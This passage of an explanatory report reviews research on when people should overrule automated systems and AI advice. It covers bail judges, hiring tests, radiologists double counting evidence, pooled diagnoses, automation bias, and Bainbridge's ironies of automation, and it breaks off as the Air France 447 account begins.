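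The hotel-review and bird-picture tasks show the split within a single experimental design. Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface, participant pool and advice accuracy, 73 per cent, in both tasks. The break-even ratio was therefore 73 to 27, or 2.7, for both.

- People alone were worse than the machine at spotting fake hotel reviews, and its advice took them only to 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, they ended up with four fewer right answers than if they had always accepted the machine's, so their ratio was below 2.7.
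- People alone were better than the machine at classifying bird pictures, and its advice took them to 90 per cent. They must have corrected at least 17 of the machine's 27 errors per 100 pictures. Even if they corrected all 27, they can have spoiled no more than 10 of its 73 right answers, which makes their ratio at least 7.3.

Putting a person in charge of the machine does not guarantee better results, however. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

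Many designers show people how confident the machine is, or explain how it reached its answer, to help them judge when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that neither feature reliably changed how well the human and machine performed together. The kind of task mattered more. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of -0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better, with an effect size of 0.19, although this average rests on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. In three experiments that divided the work between human and machine in advance, the combination did better by 0.22, but this estimate is also too uncertain to rely on.

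These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. About 98 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part. The machines also date from before mid-2023. The +0.64 for people with a machine against people alone is probably too high, because the review found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. It found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the machine alone.

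### Learning when to overrule

A reviewer can be selective only if they can find out when the machine is wrong, and most of the experiments gave them no way to do so. In their 2026 reanalysis, Berger and colleagues found that the combination of human and machine did better by about 0.34 in the conditions with feedback. They put the probability that feedback is associated with better results at 84 per cent, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

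When people got explanations but no feedback, human-machine combinations fell 0.31 short of the better of the two alone. When people got both, combinations exceeded it by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. An explanation may make a machine's answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and people may need to see some persuasive explanations turn out wrong before they can use them to tell good answers from bad. This would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations, since gains in some experiments would have cancelled losses in others.

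This result is uncertain because only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and the true effect, estimated at +0.30, could be zero or slightly negative. No experiment varied the feedback, so the experiments that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original review one at a time, and the direction of the result held in all 12 versions. This rules out the obvious alternative explanations, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain the result.

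The estimate could be too low, because most of the experiments reported a single average over the whole session, which mixes the early cases, when participants were still learning, with the later ones. In three experiments with data on each case, participants learned over time to follow a machine that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when to do so.

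Feedback helps only if it is accurate and arrives soon enough. Someone judging whether hotel reviews are fake can learn the right answer within seconds, but a radiologist often never learns it, because many chest conditions have no definitive test short of surgery.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful reviewer can go wrong by treating the machine's answer as new evidence when it isn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much new evidence can matter. In their example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor flags 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't, and so does an AI system that uses entirely different evidence. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a flagged person has a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill. About 10 healthy people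 and 49 ill people get both flags, so a person with two flags has an 83 per cent chance of being ill.

If the system uses exactly the same evidence as the doctor and always flags the same people, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the system's agreement as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice and will believe the chance is 83 per cent. Most real cases lie between complete overlap and full independence.

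Agarwal and colleagues tested for it with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI system had learned from more than 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each medical condition. The radiologists read X-rays alone, with the system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Some radiologists read the same patients in all four ways, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five senior chest specialists.

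The system working alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the system had never seen, improved the radiologists' readings by about 4 per cent, so they had useful information that it lacked. Seeing the system's predictions moved their own probabilities about 18 per cent closer to the system's and made them slightly slower, but on average no more accurate.

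The average combines cases where the predictions helped with cases where they did harm. They helped when the system was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped when the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Double counting can explain the harm. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a cloudy patch in the lung. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 50 per cent, while the system, using the same X-ray, puts it at 30 per cent. Since both estimates come from the same picture and the system's is lower, the radiologist should probably lower theirs a little. But 30 per cent is also three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their estimate instead. Multiplying the odds in the textbook way gives 79 per cent.

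The radiologists also made a second mistake: they gave the system's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. In the example, this would limit the rise to about 59 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would have made the predictions less useful but never harmful, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Of the several explanations they compared, only double counting reproduced the harm when the system was unsure.

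The researchers tested this by identifying the readings in which double counting should mislead a radiologist, about 22 per cent of the total. The predictions made those readings worse but clearly improved the quarter of readings where double counting should do no harm. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe how a radiologist combines two probabilities, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Still, double counting accounts for a pattern that is otherwise hard to explain.

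*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes two reasons why a person and a machine might fail to do better together. They may have nothing to add to each other, or the person may choose poorly when to rely on the machine. Steyvers and Kumar suggest telling these apart by combining the two sets of answers statistically and comparing the result with what the person achieves using the machine. Agarwal and colleagues made a version of this comparison with radiologists. On the usual measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the system alone scored 0.85, and the best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. The radiologists achieved none of this modest potential gain.

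The best way to divide the cases was to leave most of them to either the system alone or a radiologist alone, and few to the two together. When the system was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. If a missed finding cost less than about $100, the system handled almost all the cases, because a radiologist's reading cost about $10. At very high costs, radiologists handled about half, mostly without the system's help.

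These proportions come from one image classifier from 2019 and apply to one finding, so they shouldn't be carried over to other tools. A person making the final decision may decide better without seeing the machine's assessment, and that broader lesson is more likely to last. Someone who could combine the evidence correctly would always be better off seeing the assessment, so better training might eventually remove the need to hide it.

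### How much overlap is too much?

Amin and colleagues built a general model of double counting. In it, the person and the machine each have some clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person treats all of the machine's clues as new.

Suppose that the person has ten clues of equal quality, and that what everyone knew beforehand is worth another ten. The machine has four such clues, and the person treats its advice as entirely new information. If they already know one of the four, the advice cuts their average squared error by about 10 per cent. If they already know three, it raises the error by about 4 per cent, because counting those three twice does more harm than the new clue does good.

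When the overlap is below one half, a machine's advice always improves the person's decisions, however weak the machine. Above one half, the advice makes those decisions worse unless the machine is strong enough. When the overlap is higher still (above three-quarters, if the person's own clues are as informative as the prior knowledge), the person with the machine never beats the better of the two alone. It is then best to use the person alone until the machine performs better, and the machine alone after that.

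In this model, a machine that keeps improving always reaches a point at which it does better without the person, provided the person never learns to allow for the overlap between the machine's information and their own. If the person allows for it correctly, the advice always helps and they always add something, however good the machine. The model has no data behind it, and it assumes that people double count the shared information completely, whereas the radiologists also gave the system too little weight. Its most useful suggestion is that an AI system repeating what the expert can already see may be less helpful than a less accurate one that concentrates on what the expert tends to miss.

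### Pooling judgements made separately

The problems so far come from asking one person to merge their own opinion with the machine's. Instead, the person and the machine can answer without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule can combine them. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, so the second and third judges add no accuracy.

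*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule for combining physicians' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors. The physicians, many of them still in training, gave 40,762 diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were asked for up to five diagnoses per case in order of likelihood. The rule gives a first-place diagnosis one point, a second-place one half a point, a third-place one a third of a point, and so on. It multiplies these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases, then adds up the results for each diagnosis.

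For example, suppose one doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, a second lists heart failure and then a clot, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists asthma and then a clot. The clot comes first with 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, although it was second on every list, because each of the other diagnoses appears on only one list.

Groups that mixed doctors and models beat single doctors, single models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models. Adding one of the better models to a group of doctors generally helped more than adding another doctor. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average doctor, usually helped a little. Adding a single doctor also improved the combined answer of all five models, even though that combination alone beat 85 per cent of the doctors.

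A reviewer with a veto would have struggled to improve the machine's diagnoses, since most of the doctors were weaker than the machine. The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor listed it in about a third of those cases. When two models were both wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer, while a doctor and a model that were both wrong usually gave different ones, so correct diagnoses gathered more support when the answers were combined. The fixed weights also meant that nobody had to decide whom to believe in a particular case, which people find hard.

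The gains would probably be smaller in a clinic. Editors picked the cases partly for their teaching value, so they may have left out the common, straightforward ones that doctors mostly get right. The models are also old, and doctors will have fewer mistakes to correct as models improve. Steyvers and Kumar note that combining human and machine judgments stops helping when one is much more accurate than the other, or when the two make the same mistakes too often.

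Pooling saves no labour if a doctor has to diagnose every patient before anyone looks at the model's answer. Zöller and colleagues mention a version that takes less work, in which a second doctor gives an opinion only when the first doctor and the models disagree. With three independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, this method is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as a majority vote of all three, but needs the third judge in only 32 per cent of cases.

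The same idea can make a harmful veto useful. The reviewer in the table overrode the 90 per cent accurate machine 130 times and was right 40 times. Suppose an override takes effect only if a second reviewer, who is right 80 per cent of the time, agrees with it. About 32 of the good overrides and 18 of the bad ones would then take effect, and accuracy would rise to 91.4 per cent instead of falling to 85. This estimate is optimistic, because a case that misled the first reviewer may well mislead the second.

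In most hospitals, the pooled list would go to a doctor who is responsible for the patient and could overrule it. Zöller and colleagues' experiment with written cases also did not test whether that doctor would follow the list.

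## What happens when people at work and at home overrule automated systems?

Overruling automated systems usually didn't help in the few organisations that kept good enough records for researchers to check. Hiring managers, bail judges and a car-parts retailer's buyers all got worse results on average when they departed from a machine's recommendations, and householders' overrides of smart thermostats seem to have cancelled out the energy savings that engineers had promised. But about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm, the buyers did better than their system on new products, and child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania tended not to follow risk scores that a software fault had made wrong.

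### Hiring against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid for several weeks of initial training, but half the workers left within 99 days. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked.

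The firms introduced the test at different places and times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That counts as two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have counted as six, the most possible, so the exception rate is two out of six, or 33 per cent. The average rate was 22 per cent.

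Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above average, their recruits' stays were about 6 per cent shorter than those of an average manager's recruits at the same location. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

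The exceptions were not random, so something other than poor judgment by managers could explain the pattern. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, which is evidence against the idea that they gave up some loyalty for productivity. The green applicants may have turned the job down, which the data would not show, but the pattern also held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this explanation is less likely.

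The most direct check compares applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Greens and yellows passed over for reds stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than those reds, which suggests that the managers were wrong to prefer the reds. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4 per cent longer than those yellows, which could be due to chance.

These recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

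### Keeping slow-selling car parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha used a stronger design in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), because a retailer agreed to ignore some of its buyers' overrides at random. The company sold replacement car parts in shops across the United States. Its software used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each shop, and flagged slow sellers for removal. The buyers, who decided what the shops stocked, rejected more than half of its suggestions. For 12 months, the retailer followed their overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, for more than 30,000 products.

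Following the overrides reduced overall profitability by 5.77 per cent. It raised profitability by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market, but most car parts are not new, so the losses on older products outweighed the gains.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account of the trial from Kushwaha's own university, suggests why. The software has no sales history for a new part. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are wearing out long before an independent shop sells any, and the retailer's buyers talk to manufacturers all the time.

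A single policy for all products would therefore give up the benefit of either the buyers' knowledge or the software. If new products earned a tenth of the profit, overrides would have had to cut profit on everything else by about 9 per cent to produce the overall loss, and following the buyers only on new products would have raised total profit by about 2 per cent. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested that buyers might choose which products to stock and leave the software to decide which shops get them.

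### Departing from a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with separate scores for the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The law required judges to consider only those risks.

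Of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm recommended detaining about 160, and the judges released about 86 of them. It recommended releasing the other 840, and the judges detained about 100 of those. The judges therefore detained about as many people as the algorithm would have, but more than half of the people they detained were ones it had recommended releasing.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a more lenient judge would not look less accurate. As in the New York bail study, nobody could observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges, who received cases more or less at random within each shift. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80 per cent see 12 per cent of them get into trouble, and judges who release 90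 per cent see 13 per cent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent, the rate to expect if the algorithm released the whole group.

By this method, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen the cases to override at random.

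These shares are more reliable than any one judge's result, because most individual estimates were too imprecise to show which group a judge belonged to. A court that wanted to let only the good overriders overrule the system would therefore have trouble identifying them.

The judges might also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates and arrests. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at violent crime and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so a concern with serious offences does not explain the judges' poor record.

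The result could differ in another city with a different score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a widely used score would have made more errors than judges deciding alone and would have required cash bail too often. Overriding such a score may well be sensible.

### Turning up the heating

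At home, people can overrule machines without having to explain why. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, followed 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat trial. A random group got a free thermostat that they could program in advance and control remotely, while the others kept their old one.

Over 18 months, the smart thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09 per cent and raised gas use by 1.7 per cent, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Engineering estimates for similar homes had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but the electricity result is not, because its margin of error is nearly 4 per cent either way.

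Overrides may explain the shortfall. According to the thermostats' logs, households overrode their own programmed temperatures about 1.7 times a day, usually to a setting that used more energy. When the researchers compared the control group only with households that chose economical settings, they reproduced the engineers' predictions. This doesn't prove that overrides caused the shortfall, since people who choose economical settings may differ from others in many ways, as Brandon and colleagues acknowledge. But it fits how the engineers made their forecasts, which was to simulate a household that programs its thermostat perfectly and then leaves it alone.

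These overrides are harder to call mistakes. Someone who turns up the heating on a cold evening gets a warmer room, and the researchers measured energy use but not comfort. In the trial, the thermostats did not deliver the energy savings that justified subsidising them. That is a problem for the energy companies that paid the subsidies, but it doesn't show that the householders were worse off.

### Resisting a faulty score

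The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from an accident involving a risk score for calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced the score in August 2016 for call workers, who had to decide whether to send someone to investigate. The tool used records of the family's earlier contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies to produce a score from 1 to 20. When it predicted a very high risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home, the worker needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

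The county later discovered that the software had been getting some records wrong. Certain database queries returned zero whatever the true figure, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown.

Call workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The break-even rule requires this kind of selectiveness from a reviewer. A fully automated system would have acted on every faulty score.

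Most of the errors were small, and the faulty scores still gave a reasonable idea of the risk. The researchers also judged the workers against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, so they could show that workers resisted the faulty scores but not how many children were safer as a result. Even so, the test was realistic, since the workers didn't know they were seeing faulty scores.

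### What did the successful overriders know?

The call workers could look up many of the same records that the tool was supposed to summarise, and they had also heard what the caller said. A worker who had just read about a family's earlier referrals had good reason to doubt a low score. The car-parts buyers had heard from manufacturers about demand that had not yet reached the shops. In both cases, the person knew something specific and relevant that the machine had missed. These facts were similar to broken-leg cues, but more common.

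The judges are more puzzling, because they nearly all had the same information. They usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

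The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used details in the report that the algorithm left out, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to a witness. As in the New York study, Angelova and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the judges' decisions from only the facts that the algorithm used. The better judges were more accurate than the model of their decisions, so the other details they relied on must have helped. The worse judges were less accurate than the model of theirs, so the same kind of detail must have made their decisions worse.

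| | Judges who beat the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the algorithm that they rated as more important in a survey | Mental health, substance abuse, financial resources | Personal characteristics such as race |
| Use of the report | Gave more weight to warnings that predicted misconduct | Gave too much weight to poor predictors, such as an address in another state |
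| Conditions for release | More often treatment or counselling | More often a cash payment |
| After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct |

The last row is the clearest sign of error, since one defendant's crime is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The survey answers are weaker evidence, because people do not always know what influences them, and only about six judges were in the better group. Still, the table suggests that courts could teach judges to ignore an out-of-state address and ask whether the defendant could afford the bail, which might improve their overrides without making them less frequent.

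The hiring managers may have had no useful information of this kind. They had interviews and CVs, and Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read people. An interview gives a strong impression of an applicant even if it doesn't predict how long the applicant will stay.

### Why people overrule a machine that is usually right

The best-known explanation for why people overrule automated systems is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an automated system is known to be more accurate. In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people could earn money by relying on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students had done. People who had watched the model make forecasts became less willing to choose it, even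 when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, nobody can remove all the uncertainty from a prediction of what people will do, so even the best formula will make visible mistakes. A manager who gives up on the formula after the first bad hire will go back to a method that makes more mistakes.

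Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so people don't dislike algorithms from the start. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

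These two lines of research fit together fairly well, because most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's turned against the model after seeing it fail. One would expect judges, buyers and hiring managers to resist, because they are experienced, have their own opinions and have seen the machine make mistakes. But aversion cannot explain why some judges override well and others badly, since both groups overrode at similar rates.

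### The price of keeping a choice

Some people keep control because they like having it. In 2017 Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot reported experiments in which people could win or lose money by making simple choices themselves or delegating them. Participants kept the choice more often than they should have if they only wanted the most money. Overconfidence does not explain the result, because the researchers accounted for how well participants expected to do. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

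Suppose someone thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of winning £10 if they choose for themselves, and an 80 per cent chance if they pay an adviser £1 to choose. Choosing alone is worth £6 on average, and delegating is worth £7 after the fee. A person who understands this and still chooses alone gives up £1 on average to keep the decision. In a 2014 experiment with similar choices, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler estimated that people gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to stay in control.

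People may settle for very little control over an automated system. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' rankings on a standardised test, and offered them a model whose forecasts missed by about 17 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, about half or fewer chose to use it. When they could adjust the forecasts slightly, about 70 per cent did, and it made little difference whether the limit was ten percentiles or two.

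Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles can add at most two percentiles to its error, so people who accepted the model on these terms kept almost all of its accuracy. Without the option to adjust, many of them would have used their own, less accurate forecasts. Letting people make small adjustments can therefore improve results even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse.

### When a human monitor made the answers worse

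The benefit disappears if the person would have done just as well without the machine. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment of this kind in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's results on a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could get a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people. The researchers matched the two sources so that their recommendations were almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

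When the students had to accept the recommendation as it stood, they chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But the adjustments made the final answers less accurate on average, although the loss for the model's recommendations was small enough to be due to chance. Greater use of the model could not make up for the loss in this experiment because the alternative was equally good.

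The students were also less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less. An organisation would want the opposite from a human monitor, whose job is to catch the worst mistakes. The likely reason is that the students had only a short profile to go on. If someone with an ordinary profile did unusually badly in the test, the recommendation would be very wrong but would look sensible.

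A human monitor is a good safeguard against errors that look absurd. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention unmonitored pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who glanced at those prices would have stopped them, even without special knowledge of the market. But a monitor may be useless against an equally large error that looks normal.

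### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a person accepts a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of omission, such as a radiologist overlooking a tumour because the software didn't flag it. It can also lead to errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering an invasive test because the software recommended it, although the patient's notes show that it is unnecessary.

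De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more likely. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as working out which part of an aircraft has failed, where a person could in principle find the right answer. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where every method is often wrong. Time pressure and complexity seem to encourage automation bias, while having to account for one's decisions to others seems to reduce it.

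The effort a correction takes also affects whether people make it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

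Making overrides harder, for instance by requiring a written reason, should discourage careless ones, but it may also discourage people from correcting errors. The call workers in Allegheny County still overrode faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, perhaps because a child's safety gave them more reason to make the effort than a table of emissions gave people online.

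Attitudes to AI, which the researchers had surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But Beck and colleagues did not assign anyone to be sceptical, and more careful people may also be more sceptical. If so, making people distrust the machine would not make them better checkers.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence that judges over-rely on automated recommendations. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting that a defendant would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations' influence shrank over time, whereas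 growing dependence would have increased it.

This evidence about judges is reassuring but limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and nearly all the evidence is American and concerns a few scores. A judge who often overrides the machine may still accept its wrong answers in the remaining cases, and we can't tell from a high override rate alone whether that happens. People are also usually averse to relying on machines for tasks like predicting whether someone will reoffend, so the finding may not apply to a doctor reading a scan.

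A person may also follow a machine without believing it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the rate of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation that fits the results is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, better information about the algorithm's accuracy would do little to change their behaviour, because they are responding to the risk of blame.

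### Do explanations help people choose when to overrule?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations of the machine's answers made no reliable difference overall, although they may help people who also get feedback. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl that suggests why explanations often don't help. An AI system read 134,436 short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the words behind each prediction and could override it. Some of the words were relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others indicated gender, such as "he" or "she".

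People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanation gave people a reason to object to the system's method but didn't show whether a particular answer was wrong. For example, a system that guesses "teacher" partly because a biography contains the word "she" is using a bad method, but the woman may still be a teacher.

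De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar result for Facebook's News Feed, where explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

The call workers in Allegheny County could compare the score with the family's records, which was more useful than an explanation of the score. An explanation would have correctly shown that the score was low because the data listed no earlier referrals for the family, but only a worker with access to the records could have known that the data were wrong.

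## Can a person supervise a machine and take over in an emergency?

The call workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores partly because they were still doing the job themselves. A supervisor who only watches a machine that nearly always works is much less able to catch its errors. Few people can reliably notice a rare failure within seconds and take over well. People who take over successfully have mostly kept practising and had time to think.

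### The tasks that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over adjustments that operators used to make by hand. She argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, which usually means checking that the machine is working and taking over when it isn't.

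Taking over is the hardest part of controlling a process by hand, because something has already gone wrong, and it is the part operators practice least under automation. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.

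Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and Bainbridge thought people could acquire it only by using it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing in order to control it. Before automation, operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

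Watching the machine is not easy either. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and human judgement that was too poor to make the decisions may also be too poor to evaluate the results.

A good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler is slowly failing, a thermostat runs it for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees, until one cold night the boiler runs constantly and the temperature still falls. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to raise an alarm when they were making unusually large corrections to hold their target.

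She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. Where stopping a process is cheap and simple, the machine could stop it automatically. She wrote that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

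### How quickly attention and skill fade

Bainbridge claimed that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her source was Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. The decline is serious, but "impossible" overstates it because people still noticed most of the jumps.

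People supervise a machine much less well when they have other work to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave people a simulated flying task in which they steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to notice. They caught about a third of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 80 per cent when it alternated between high and low. People with nothing to do but watch the engine gauges caught nearly all of them, but the sessions were short and the faults far more frequent than in a real cockpit.

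The evidence on skill is more mixed. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various parts of the automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that Bainbridge was more right about diagnosis than about hand control.

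### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

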